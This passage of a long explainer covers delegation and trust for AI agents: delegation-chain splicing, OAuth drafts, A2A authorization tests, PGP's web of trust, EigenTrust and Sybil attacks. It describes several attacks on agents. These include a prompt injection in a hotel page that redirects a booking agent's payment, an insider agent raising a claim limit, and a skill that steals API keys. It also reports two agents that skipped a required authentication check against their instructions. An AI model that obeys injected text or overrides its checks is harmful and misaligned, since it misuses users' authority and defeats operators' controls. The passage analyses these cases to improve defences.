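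They also settled a disagreement about a precedent. Chhaya had cited CVE-2025-55241, a flaw in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that manages logins for companies. *One Token to rule them all* (2025), the discoverer's account, describes two faults. Microsoft's services used signed "actor tokens" to act for users, but they put each one inside an unsigned token that named the user. An old interface also failed to check that the actor token came from the same customer organisation as the data. With a token from a test organisation, the discoverer could have acted as any user, including administrators, in almost any other organisation that used Entra ID.

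Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft fixed it three days after it was reported and found no sign of abuse in its telemetry. The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, because the old interface didn't log requests to read data.

Lombardo pointed out that the Entra flaw depended on a missing signature, while splicing works with every signature in place. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented. The missing organisation check is a closer parallel to splicing, because the interface accepted a genuine token outside the context it was meant for. The flaw shows how much damage such a mistake can do, but it isn't evidence that anyone has spliced a chain.

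### Signatures for every hop

Several proposals would add signed evidence for each step in a chain. In *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), the authorization server signs a receipt whenever it adds an agent to a token. The receipt names the user, the agent and the server, and contains a hash of the previous receipt, so nobody can alter an old one without breaking the link. It can also contain the identifier of the token it was made for, which makes it harder to attach to a different token. A service at another company can then check who added each agent without trusting the last server's account of the whole history.

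Receipts would not have stopped the hospital splice. The authorization server had found both inputs valid, so it would have signed a receipt for the report generator. McGuinness acknowledges that a valid set of receipts proves only that trusted issuers attested to the hops. When a chain crosses company boundaries, the same user may have different names at different companies, so the draft allows older receipts to name a different user. A receipt from someone else's chain could then fit into this one if it names the same agent. McGuinness therefore tells services not to base authorization on older receipts unless they can confirm that the names belong to one person.

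Prasad and colleagues require more from the agents. Their six profiles combine two kinds of evidence with three levels of disclosure, in which a service sees the whole chain, part of it or only the current agent. In the "declared" profiles, the authorization server vouches for the chain. In the "verified" profiles, the acting agent also signs a proof that covers the user, the chain so far, the target and the time. The server should normally accept this proof for only about a minute. The server also adds a hash of each proof to a running record, so later proofs depend on earlier ones.

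The draft's proof requirement would stop an attacker who had copied the report generator's credential but not its private key. An accomplice could still sign, so the draft also requires the server to check that the acting agent was an intended recipient of the incoming token. This check is close to Dissanayaka's rule.

A rival draft, *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), argues that the existing "act" field contains names but not the limits set at each hop, and that the delegating agent doesn't cryptographically confirm the entries. Recording the limits would help an auditor find where a permission grew. Confirmation by the delegating agent wouldn't help in the hospital, where the attacker controls that agent.

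The proposals compare as follows when an attacker controls the notes agent:

| Repair | If the attacker copied the helper's credential | If the helper is an accomplice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's token lists the permitted agents | Stops the splice unless the helper is on the list | Same | Someone has to know the helpers in advance |
| The token's audience has to match the acting agent | Stops the splice unless the server readily issues a token for that helper | Same | A request to the server at each hop |
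| The server signs a receipt | Leaves a record but doesn't stop the splice | Same | Larger tokens |
| The acting agent signs a proof | Stops the splice if the helper's private key is safe | Doesn't stop it | A key for every agent, and long storage of proofs |

The most useful fix therefore needs the least new cryptography. A server that checks whether this agent may bring in that helper can stop both versions of the attack, provided its policy is sound. Signed proofs are more useful afterwards, when companies disagree about who did what.

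It is unclear which draft, if any, will become a standard. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told a meeting on 1 June that there were too many drafts about AI for one person to read and asked how the group should choose which to take up.

### From 120 euros to 9,000

A chain can also name the right agents in the right order even though one of them has changed the amount. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), tests this with a mock medical claim sent over A2A. A client starts the claim, and a patient agent writes the authorization, which specifies the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action. A hospital agent validates the claim and forwards it to an insurance agent, which decides on it.

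Each agent signs its own requests with an Ed25519 key. The authorization travels with separate evidence that contains the authorization's hash, the path of agents, a validity period and a nonce. An HMAC, the kind of keyed hash used in macaroons, protects this evidence. When the claim arrives, the insurance agent checks who sent the request and whether the authorization still matches the evidence.

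Donno and colleagues tried fifteen attacks, and the system rejected fourteen. Five of those each changed a different field of the authorization, and the same hash comparison detected all five. The other rejected attacks included a false sender, altered text, an extra agent in the path, a reused request and expired evidence.

The attack that passed altered the patient agent's grant to the hospital agent, adding permission to approve reimbursements. The path check accepted the altered grant because it checks only the order of the agents and the final destination, and never compares one grant's permissions with the next. Donno and colleagues tested the path check alone. In a complete request, an outsider's change would have invalidated the HMAC. The test therefore shows that the design doesn't enforce attenuation, but it doesn't demonstrate a working break-in.

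In a separate experiment, the attacker was an insider, the hospital agent. The design gives the same HMAC key to every component that creates or checks evidence, and in this test the hospital agent had it. It raised the limit from 120 to 9,000 euros, recomputed the hash and the HMAC, added its own entry to the path and signed a new request with its own key. The request passed every check, including those in the insurance agent's own application.

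The HMAC worked as designed. It showed that someone with the key had produced the evidence, and the hospital agent had the key. In the NTNU design, any agent that can check the limit can also change it. Macaroons avoid this problem because the root key never leaves the service that issued the token.

Donno and colleagues suggest preserving the originator's signature along the whole chain, having each agent sign its own delegation, or using tokens whose permissions agents can only narrow. Preserving the signature would directly address the 9,000-euro problem, because the hospital agent could check a limit signed by the patient agent but couldn't raise it. The agents in the prototype already have suitable keypairs, so the fix looks fairly easy.

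But the hospital agent could still claim the full 120 euros for a treatment that never took place. The first signature would come from the patient agent, software that writes the authorization after the client starts the claim. If it misunderstands what the client wants, the mistake will remain in the chain.

The full set of checks took a median of 5.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.02 milliseconds for the unprotected workflow, and 95% of runs took no more than 13.2 milliseconds. The data sent grew from 513 to 3,870 bytes. The timings exclude network time, but the overhead is small for a process that involves several language models.

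The security results are harder to generalise. The medical data were synthetic, and all four agents knew the path in advance, which is much easier to check than a path that agents choose as they go. The agents also kept their lists of used nonces in memory and lost them on restart, so they might then accept a copied request that had not yet expired. The researchers repeated five of the attacks a hundred times each and the system rejected all 500 attempts, but they note that this doesn't estimate how often it would catch other attacks.

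### The right agent, following the wrong instructions

Even if the history is true and nobody has changed the limits, someone can still mislead an agent into misusing its authority. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy: a party that lacks its permissions tricks it into using them.

Ordinary software can have this problem too. A reporting program, for example, might have permission to write to every folder on a company's server. An employee with no access to the payroll folder asks the program to save a report there, under the name of the payroll file. The server lets the program overwrite the file because the program has permission to write to that folder. One remedy is for the employee to send their own grant with the request, and for the program to use that grant instead of its broader permissions. A delegation chain makes this possible because it can show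 whose authority the program is acting on.

Prompt injection is harder to deal with. An attacker may hide an instruction in a hotel's web page that tells a booking agent to pay a deposit to a different hotel. If the agent obeys, it uses the traveller's grant, which it rightfully holds, and signs the payment with its own key. The attacker sends no request and presents no grant, so the payment service finds a chain that is accurate in every detail.

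The grant does limit the damage. If it allows hotel payments of up to 200 euros, the attacker can't take 2,000 in one payment. But the grant doesn't distinguish the hotel the traveller would have chosen from the one the attacker chose. Prasad and colleagues warn that a valid chain doesn't make the content of a request safe or correct. They also say that checking for the intended recipient reduces the risk of confused deputies but doesn't remove it. The check wouldn't stop this attack, because the booking agent was an intended recipient.

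### Agents that ran their own identity checks

An agent can also fail by not doing the check properly. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Berlin let language models run the whole identity check. They set up two security domains, standing in for two organisations, with two agents in each. Every agent had a DID, with its public keys on a shared ledger, and credentials signed by an issuer. Separate tools did the cryptography. The model decided when to call them, what to send and what to do next, following steps the researchers had written in its standing instructions.

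In two of the tests, agents in the same organisation had to authenticate each other, and then one issued a credential to the other. The researchers ran each of these tests 100 times per model. In a third test, agents from different organisations authenticated each other over A2A, ten times per model. The models came from OpenAI and included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions, so there were at least 840 runs in total.

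Many runs never finished. GPT-4.1 succeeded nearly every time in two of the three tests but had a low success rate in the other, although the instructions were largely the same. Agents asked again for data they already had, or waited forever for a message after both sides had authenticated. Some models dropped or misspelled fields while copying a credential. These mistakes mostly didn't weaken security, because an altered credential fails its signature check and the process stops.

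In one run with a worse outcome, one agent failed to authenticate itself, but the two agents agreed that checking only one side was good enough and issued the credential, against their instructions. If the agent that failed was the one asking for the credential, it would have received a valid signature from a genuine issuer, and no later verifier could have seen from the signature that the issuer had skipped a step.

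Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues measured how often the agents dropped a check when no attacker was involved, and found one incident in at least 840 runs. Someone who set out to persuade the agents might succeed far more often. However, the models are now more than a year old, and newer ones would probably follow the steps more reliably. The researchers also caution that the results depend heavily on their set-up.

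The incident is awkward for the design because Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues used a model partly so that agents could adapt the procedure. Their example was switching to one-way authentication when the situation allowed it, and the two agents made that switch when they should not have.

The researchers next plan to have ordinary code pass the credentials between the agents and the checking tools. The NTNU prototype already works this way in one respect: its code runs the required checks before the agent's application sees the request, and stops if any check fails. Under such a rule, the issuing tool in the Berlin tests would not have signed until both sides had passed, whatever the agents had agreed. This repair would add the least running time of any, and it probably has the clearest benefit. In the Berlin tests, looking up the keys and running the tools took less than 1% of the total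 time, and the models took up most of the rest.

Code can enforce only rules that someone can write down, so it can't check whether the traveller would have wanted this hotel. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues would also leave the model to decide which credentials to share and how to interpret the claims in other agents' credentials, including claims in free text. Someone could therefore hide instructions in a credential too, and the model would still have to read them even if a valid signature showed who wrote the text.

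## How is trust computed from one party's word about another?

A signature on a voucher shows who wrote it, but the verifier still has to decide how much to trust the signer. Suppose a hotel hears from a booking agent it has never dealt with. The agent has a voucher from a travel agency that the hotel doesn't know either, and the agency has one from a trade association that the hotel has worked with for years. Users of encrypted email faced the same problem in the early 1990s, and several proposals for agents borrow from their solution.

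### Signing another person's key

PGP, which Phil Zimmermann released at that time, and its free successor GnuPG let people encrypt and sign email with keypairs. Before Alice writes to Blake, she needs to know that the public key she has for Blake isn't an impostor's. She can meet Blake, compare the key's fingerprint (a short hash), then sign Blake's key with her own. By signing, she vouches that the key belongs to Blake, and anyone who relies on Alice can skip the meeting. PGP's users call the resulting network of signatures the web of trust.

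*Validating other keys on your public keyring*, a chapter of the GnuPG handbook, distinguishes a key's validity from trust in its owner. A key is valid for Alice if she accepts that it belongs to the person it names. Trust is her opinion of how carefully that person checks other people's keys. She may be certain that Blake's key is genuine and still think he would sign other keys without checking them. She assigns each key's owner one of four trust levels: unknown, none, marginal or full. GnuPG keeps these levels private and leaves them out when she exports a key.

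By default, GnuPG treats a key as valid if the user has signed it, or if one fully trusted person or three marginally trusted people have. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the path of signatures back to the user's key can have at most five steps.

In the handbook's example, a key is valid if two marginally trusted people have signed it. Alice has signed the keys of Blake and Dharma, and they have both signed Chloe's key. Dharma and Chloe have signed Francis's key. If Alice trusts Blake and Dharma marginally, Chloe's key becomes valid but Francis's does not, because Alice has no opinion of Chloe's judgement. Once she trusts Chloe marginally, Francis's key becomes valid.

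With so few levels, the rule can give odd results. Jonczy, Wüthrich and Haenni compare two cases in *A Probabilistic Trust Model for GnuPG*, again with two marginal signatures required. In the first, Alice has signed the keys of two fully trusted people. Each of them has signed the key of a different marginally trusted person, and those two have signed Bob's key, which is therefore valid. In the second, Alice has signed the keys of many marginally trusted people. Each of them has signed the key of a different fully trusted person, and all of those fully trusted people have signed Bob's key. Even with a hundred such chains, Bob's key is not valid, because each fully trusted person's key has only one marginal signature. This happens although the people in these chains are as reliable as those in the first case.

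### How large the web was, and how it broke

Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, downloaded a December 2009 snapshot of the PGP public key servers' database. It held 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 valid ones had signed another key or been signed by one. Two people can check each other's keys only if paths of signatures run in both directions between their keys. The largest group with such paths between every pair had about 45,000 keys.

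Even in this core, the five-step limit put some keys out of reach. No key could reach more than 40,100 others, and three quarters of the keys could reach 30,500 or fewer. These figures are upper limits, because a path is useful only if the user trusts the people along it, and the servers don't record that trust. Most keys in the core had signatures from only one or two others, so many users could never collect three marginal signatures for a key and needed a single path of fully trusted people.

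The core was robust, since Ulrich and colleagues had to remove 14,000 keys at random to halve it. Participation was the weaker point. A signing service run by the German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them were in the core. Each of the others could have joined by signing any one key in the core.

In 2019 the key servers failed for a different reason. They accepted any signature on any key from anyone and never deleted anything. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, the developer dkg reported about 55,000 junk signatures on dkg's own key, totaling 17 MiB, and more than twice as many on the key of another developer, Robert J. Hansen. GnuPG usually could no longer import dkg's key from the servers. On a machine that already had the key, checking one signed software release took 145 seconds of processor time instead of the normal time of less than one second. Neal (2019)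 wrote that nobody could prevent such attacks without redesigning the servers' software.

Ulrich and colleagues had argued that an attacker would gain little from a mass of fake signers, because Alice would have to assign trust to each one by hand. That argument still holds, but this attacker only needed the junk signatures to make the genuine vouchers too much work to read, which didn't require fooling anyone.

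The repair removed genuine signatures along with the junk. In *gpg*, a note on a change to the program, GnuPG's main developer, Koch, explained that it would no longer import other people's signatures from key servers by default, which made the servers unusable for the web of trust. Debian, which distributes free software, made a similar change and also switched to a server that leaves out such signatures, according to its notice on a mailing list run by GNU (2019). A reader's comment on LWN's *OpenPGP certificate flooding* (2019) quotes an earlier article in which Koch called the web of trust inherently broken because only geeks understand it, it reveals who has met whom, and it doesn't scale.

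A smaller, managed version has worked better. Wolf and González Quiroga's *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* describes how Debian maintains a keyring for its own volunteers because it found the fully decentralised web insufficient by itself. An agent would face the same danger in any system that lets strangers attach vouchers to its record. The agent could avoid this by choosing which vouchers to present, or the verifier could read only those from signers it recognises.

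### Multiplying along a path

GnuPG sorts keys into a few categories, but a hotel that has to choose between several booking agents may want a number for each. The simplest method gives every link in a chain a probability that it is sound and multiplies them. Suppose the hotel gives the trade association 0.9, the association gives the travel agency 0.8, and the agency gives the booking agent 0.7:

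0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

Every link is at least 0.7, but the agent ends up with roughly even odds. Multiplying the numbers is correct only if they are probabilities and the links fail independently. If the agency's 0.7 is a rating for good service, the product has no clear meaning.

Now suppose a second chain of the same strength leads to the agent through a different association and a different agency. The agent is sound if at least one chain holds, so if the chains are independent, its score is

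1 − (1 − 0.504)² = 0.754

If both chains start with the same association, a failure at that first link breaks both, so the correct score is 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)²] = 0.726, where 0.9 is the shared link and 0.56 is the product of the last two. If the two agencies are one person with two keys, the second chain adds no evidence and the score stays at 0.504. The hotel sees two chains of valid signatures in every case, so it can't tell from the signatures which score applies.

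Jonczy and colleagues built a version of GnuPG that correctly handles visible overlaps between paths. In one of their examples, three paths to a key share two introducers. The correct probability is 0.581, but treating the paths as independent would give 0.602. At the 0.6 threshold used in their sample session, that error would make the program accept a key it should reject. Because an exact calculation can take exponentially longer as the network grows, the program estimates the probability from 2,000 random trials. Jonczy and colleagues note that overlaps can also be invisible, as when one person controls several keys. Their method can't correct for those.

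### EigenTrust on three agents

In the hotel's method, each verifier calculates its own score from its own starting point. EigenTrust instead gives each participant one score that everyone uses. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it in 2003, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, for networks where strangers, called peers, downloaded files from each other and some of the files were fake.

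Each peer counts its good downloads from every other peer, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides each result by their total so that its ratings add up to 1, which stops a dishonest peer from giving others arbitrarily high ratings. A peer's score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own score. Since the raters' scores also depend on ratings, the algorithm starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

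Take three agents. A has had eight more good jobs than bad ones from B, and two more from C, so its ratings are 0.8 and 0.2. B and C each divide their ratings equally between the other two:

```
ratings by A:   B 0.8   C 0.2
ratings by B:   A 0.5   C 0.5
ratings by C:   A 0.5   B 0.5
```

In the first round, B's score becomes 0.8 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.433. The later rounds go as follows:

| Round | A | B | C |
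|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.283 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.258 |
| Settled | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |

Now suppose B and C collude and each gives its whole rating to the other. A's score falls to zero after one round. B and C then swap scores of 0.6 and 0.4 every round, so the calculation never settles.

Kamvar and colleagues solve both problems with pre-trusted peers, whom the network's operators choose in advance. In each round, every score becomes

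new score = (1 − a) × (weighted ratings) + a × p

where a is a constant below 1 and p is the peer's share of the advance trust. If A is the only pre-trusted agent and a is 0.2, the scores settle at 0.2 for A, 0.427 for B and 0.373 for C. The colluders still hold 80% of the trust, but only because A rated them well. If A stops rating them, the algorithm assigns A's ratings to the pre-trusted agents, which here means A itself, and both colluders drop to zero.

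Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers "essential" and warn that the results suffer if even one of them belongs to a group of colluders. They suggest choosing the network's designers and leave other ways of choosing to future research. EigenTrust therefore still needs a trust root that everyone shares, whereas in GnuPG each user starts from their own key.

In simulations where up to 70% of peers were malicious but didn't know each other in advance, only about 10% of downloads were fake, and most of those came from honest peers who passed on bad files by mistake. The scores are only relative. B's 0.4 is its share of the trust among these three agents, which could all be excellent or all be terrible. An agent with a bad record also gets the same zero rating as one nobody has tried.

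### Is trust transitive?

Path multiplication and EigenTrust both assume that A's trust in B extends to what B says about C. Kamvar and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a peer that supplies genuine files will probably rate others truthfully too. But in one attack they consider, some attackers exploit this assumption by supplying only genuine files to earn high ratings, then using their influence to raise the scores of others who supply only fakes.

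An honest party can also be a poor judge of others. A hotel booking agent that has never lost a reservation may still recommend a restaurant agent after a single successful order. Its booking record is very weak evidence of its ability to pick restaurant agents.

GnuPG avoids this mistake by asking Alice to rate each introducer's judgement herself. A five-step path goes through four introducers, so she has to judge how carefully each one checks keys. Ulrich and colleagues consider this infeasible across the whole web of trust and think users can sensibly judge only short paths through people they know.

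The other answer is for those who vouch to state what they are vouching for. The OpenPGP standard, which defines the message format for PGP and GnuPG, has numbered levels for this, as Jonczy and colleagues note. At level 0, the signer vouches only that the key is genuine. Level 1 adds that the key's owner is a reliable introducer of others, and level 2 that the owner can be relied on to choose level 1 introducers. Higher levels continue the pattern. In the earlier example, the hotel would have to rate the association at level 2, the association would have to sign for the agency at level 1, and the agency could then sign for the booking agent at level 0. If the association had signed for the agency only at level 0, the hotel could not rely on the agency's signature for the booking agent.

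The levels answer the logical objection because every link before the last now concerns the judgement that the next link depends on. Evidence for the higher levels is much harder to get. The hotel knows from years of business whether the association keeps its promises. To learn whether the association endorses agencies that judge agents well, the hotel would have to follow up those agencies and then the agents they endorsed. Few verifiers keep such records, so many high-level vouchers would be little better than guesses. Trust can reasonably pass along a chain as far as somebody has checked how earlier recommendations turned out, which for most agents is probably no more than a step or two.

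### A chain of transmitters for agent software

A proposal of this kind appeared in January 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Specter (2026) reported in *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* that Rufio, an agent security researcher, had scanned all 286 skills in ClawdHub, a library of add-ons for agents. One posed as a weather tool but read the file in which most agents keep their API keys and sent the contents to an outside website. An agent called eudaemon_0 then proposed that every skill carry an "isnad chain", a record of who wrote it, who audited it and who vouches for it. In the same post, eudaemon_0 called for signed skills, lists of the permissions each skill needs, and shared security scans.

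In Islamic scholarship, an isnad is the list of named people who passed on a hadith, a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Besides checking that the chain was complete, hadith scholars asked whether each transmitter had an upright character and an accurate memory, and whether neighbours in the chain could have met. They recorded the answers in biographical dictionaries. One transmitter with a poor memory could weaken a chain even if the others were respected. The Moltbook proposal, as Specter describes it, would name the auditors but has no procedure for judging them.

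Cryptography can replace part of the scholars' work. A signed hash shows that a skill is identical, byte for byte, to the one the auditor examined, so nobody has to remember the text accurately. It doesn't show whether the auditor is honest or competent. A public record of how many malicious skills each auditor had approved would be the nearest equivalent of a biographical dictionary. The word "chain" is also misleading, because each hadith transmitter repeated what the previous one had said, whereas the author, the auditor and the voucher's signer can all examine the same file directly. Their statements are more like separate references, which a verifier would have to weigh individually.

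The isnad chain was still a proposal in mid-February. Beardy (2026), an AI agent that writes the column *Moltbook Weekly*, left open whether anyone would build it and preferred permission limits that the software running a skill could enforce. Another agent quoted in the column argued that 847 successful, undisputed transactions were better evidence than vouchers from three agents. If the transactions were real, that record is closer to what hadith scholars wanted to know about a transmitter.

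### Signed endorsements in working software

*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) describes a working format for signed endorsements, designed for verifiers with no network connection, such as those in disaster response and supply chains. Each statement contains its issuer's public key, and the issuer's name includes a hash of that key. A "vouch" endorses a single statement, identified by its hash, for a stated set of purposes. An issuer can revoke a statement or "burn" its own identity, which cancels everything it has signed.

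The verifier first discards whatever the revocations and burns in its possession have cancelled. It then looks for a path from a party it trusts to the statement in question, and keeps only the purposes that appear at every step:

```
hotel trusts the association for:           bookings, payments
association endorses the agency's vouch:    bookings
agency endorses the agent's statement:      bookings, refunds
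what the hotel can accept:                  bookings
```

Vouchsafe either accepts or rejects a request, without giving it a score. The request must succeed on a single path. Several weak paths can't be combined into a strong one, so the paths don't need to be independent.

It also treats transitivity more strictly than OpenPGP's levels do. Since the association's vouch contains the hash of the agency's vouch, the agency has to write its vouch first. The association endorses that particular judgement, which it can inspect, rather than the agency's judgement in general. But it has to sign again for each new agent the agency recommends. The hashes also rule out circular chains, although two agents can still endorse each other's earlier statements.

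Kuri has published a JavaScript implementation that runs in ordinary browsers. The evidence for its security is reasoning about possible attacks, without measurements. A vouch can also grant permission if the verifier allows actions based on the vouch's purposes. A hotel that uses Vouchsafe therefore has to decide for itself whether "bookings" means that the agent is good at making them or has permission to make them.

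Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, designed their system for AI agents from the start. One agent signs an attestation that another has a named capability, such as weather forecasting, with a confidence between 0 and 1. It publishes the attestation through Nostr, a network of relay servers that store and forward signed messages. A verifier follows paths of up to four steps from starting points that its operator has chosen. It multiplies the confidences and, by default, also halves the result at every step. The hotel's path would then score

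0.5³ × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.063

and it would take eleven such paths to bring the agent above 0.5.

NostrAgent combines paths as if they were independent. Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that this makes scores too high when paths overlap, and calculate that the error is at most 1/16 for a pair of two-step paths that share a step. With more paths, the error can be much larger. Suppose a verifier has full confidence in one introducer, which has full confidence in ten agents, and all ten have full confidence in a newcomer. NostrAgent's formula gives the newcomer 0.74. If each link has a 0.5 chance of being sound, as the halving implies, the correct figure is 0.47. The correct figure could never exceed 0.5, however many agents vouched for the newcomer, because every path depends on the same introducer.

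The formula also counts an attestation that B forecasts the weather well as a reason to believe B's attestations, even though it is no evidence that B can judge other forecasters. OpenPGP's levels were meant to prevent this mistake. An operator could define "judging weather agents" as a separate capability and accept only attestations of that capability in the middle of a path. To prevent smear campaigns, the system doesn't allow negative attestations, so a bad experience affects a score only if an earlier supporter lowers or withdraws its attestation.

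Larsen and Moghaddam built a prototype in Python and tested it with five agents and three relays on local machines. Checking one attestation took 0.017 milliseconds. Calculating a score took 3 milliseconds in a simulated network of 100 agents but 2.4 seconds in one of 500. Each simulated agent had dozens of links, whereas keys in the PGP core have about nine signatures on average, so a sparser network of the same size would be faster. Their flooding test sent 200 messages, far fewer than the 55,000 signatures on dkg's key.

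The simulated networks were also random, so two agents with a contact in common were no more likely to be linked than any other two. In the PGP core, two neighbours of the same key had a signature between them almost half the time. Real vouchers tend to come from groups of acquaintances, so the paths through them overlap far more often. Larsen and Moghaddam have not yet measured how much this overlap inflates the scores.

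## Why can a stranger not be judged from vouchers alone?

Overlapping paths inflate a trust score most when one party controls everyone who vouches. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that registers many extra identities to raise its reputation. The identities vouch for each other and build up clean histories, so another agent that checks the record finds what looks like a popular supplier with many independent endorsements. Identities that one party secretly controls are called Sybil identities.

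An honest newcomer has no history and no voucher from anyone the verifier recognises, a position called a cold start. The newcomer and a Sybil identity made a minute ago look the same to a hotel, because each presents a new key and a valid signature.

*Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2011) distinguishes Sybil attacks from dishonest feedback and from "whitewashing", in which a cheat abandons a name with a bad reputation and returns under a new one. Sybil attacks and whitewashing both depend on new names being easy to create, and there are mathematical limits on what a verifier can do about either.

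### Telling one party from many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether a computer can tell that two identities belong to different parties if it knows them only from their messages. The model favours the honest side by assuming that every message arrives within a fixed time, nobody can block anyone else, and nobody can forge a signature. But it has no central authority to vouch for identities.

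Under these conditions, the hotel can establish that two identities are separate only by setting them a task that one party could not do alone. Douceur considers tests of bandwidth, storage and computing power. To test computing power, the hotel sends each identity a random number y and a deadline. The identity has to find two values x and z such that the hash of x, y and z joined ends in n zeros in binary. The only known method is trial and error, which takes on the order of a billion attempts if n is 30. The hotel can check the answer with a single hash.

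The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest legitimate agent to solve by the deadline. An attacker with ρ times that agent's computing power can solve ρ puzzles in the same time and present ρ identities. For example, if the weakest agent runs on one small rented machine, an attacker who rents a thousand such machines can present a thousand identities.

The hotel also has to test everyone at the same time. If it tests one identity on Monday and another on Tuesday, the same machine can pass both, and over time the attacker can present any number of identities. Storage tests are a partial exception, because the hotel can give each identity a large amount of random data to store, keep asking for pieces of it, and drop any identity that fails to answer. But the data would fill most of every honest agent's storage for as long as the agent wanted to stay accepted.

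Vouchers make the problem worse. Suppose the hotel accepts any agent with vouchers from three agents it has already accepted. An attacker with three times the resources of the weakest agent can get three identities through the puzzle, and so can three accomplices with one machine each. Those three identities can then vouch for any number of others.

Vouchers from honest verifiers can still mislead. Suppose 300 honest verifiers each test newcomers at a time they choose. An attacker with a single weak machine solves the puzzles of three verifiers under one name, then those of three more under a second name, and so on until it has 100 names. Each name then has vouchers from three honest verifiers that tested it.

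Douceur concludes that these tests work only if all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network, and they look no more realistic for AI agents, whose operators range from hobbyists to companies with data centers.

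This result concerns only whether two identities belong to different agents. A hotel that deals with one honest agent under two names may lose nothing. The result matters when the hotel counts endorsements, or spreads its bookings over several agents so that one failure can't affect them all.

The result doesn't apply if an authority ties each identity to one party, and a system may rely on such an authority without its users noticing. One of Douceur's examples is a storage system that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so relied on the organisation that allocates them. A proposed privacy feature for those addresses would have weakened the system's protection without any change to the system itself.

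### What a free name costs everyone else

Even if the hotel could see a complete and truthful record for every name, a cheat could escape a bad record by making a new key. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study this problem with a repeated game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. A player's payoff is:

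| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

After each round, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives. Everyone can see what each name has done. A new name is free, and a player who takes one looks just like a new arrival.

If names were permanent, players could sustain cooperation by cooperating with newcomers and anyone who followed the rules in the last round, and defecting against anyone who broke them. If new names are free, a player can defect, earn a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and return in the next round under a new name, and everyone will cooperate with them as a newcomer.

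Friedman and Resnick propose a system of dues for newcomers. A newcomer cooperates with a veteran in good standing, but the veteran defects in a randomly chosen share q of rounds. Two veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, as do two newcomers. Anyone who breaks these rules meets only defection until they take a new name.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round, the population is large and nobody makes mistakes. A player then has a 0.1 chance of meeting a newcomer and a 0.9 chance of meeting a veteran, so the expected payoffs per round are:

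```
newcomer:   0.1 × 1        +  0.9 × (1 − 2q)   =   1 − 1.8q
veteran:    0.1 × (1 + q)  +  0.9 × 1          =   1 + 0.1q
difference:                                        1.9q
```

A veteran who betrays a cooperating partner gains 1 point at once. With a probability of 0.9 the veteran is still in the game in the next round, and then has to play as a newcomer. The expected loss is therefore 0.9 × 1.9q = 1.71q. Betrayal stops being profitable when this loss is at least 1, so q has to be at least 0.585. In general, the smallest sufficient value is

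q = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)],

which is close to one half when few players leave each round.

With q at 0.585, a newcomer can expect to lose about 0.05 points in the first round, while a veteran earns 1.06. The average payoff per round across all players is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. Most newcomers are honest, but they all bear this loss because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

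Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone.) The theorem assumes that less than 30% of the players leave each round, that the population is large, and that players occasionally make mistakes or act out of malice. The assumption about mistakes is essential because without them, everyone could cooperate with newcomers but threaten to defect forever after a single betrayal, and the threat would deter everyone from betraying. In a large population, however, somebody soon defects by mistake, and carrying out the threat ends all cooperation.

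The proof relies on veterans doing enough better than newcomers to make starting again unattractive. The most efficient way to create this difference is for veterans to exploit newcomers, because the pair still earns 1 point in total, whereas mutual defection earns nothing. Friedman and Resnick find that dues that go to veterans are more efficient than slow starts, such as a hotel giving new agents only small jobs until they have proved themselves.

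Online markets already had customs of this kind. On eBay, a seller might ship at once to an established buyer but wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

The dues have to grow with the gain from betrayal. If a veteran in the example had a single chance to gain 5 points by betrayal, defecting against newcomers in every round (q = 1) would lower the cheat's expected payoff in the next round by only 1.71. Newcomers' dues would have to last several rounds to make such a betrayal unprofitable.

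*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models this problem for markets in which AI agents can replace their identities. A better record attracts more business, which gives the agent more future income to lose but also more to steal at once. The agent stays honest only if the lost income, the cost of starting again and any forfeited deposit add up to more than it could steal. A good record can therefore reassure the hotel when the agent has most to gain from cheating.

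### Fees and single names

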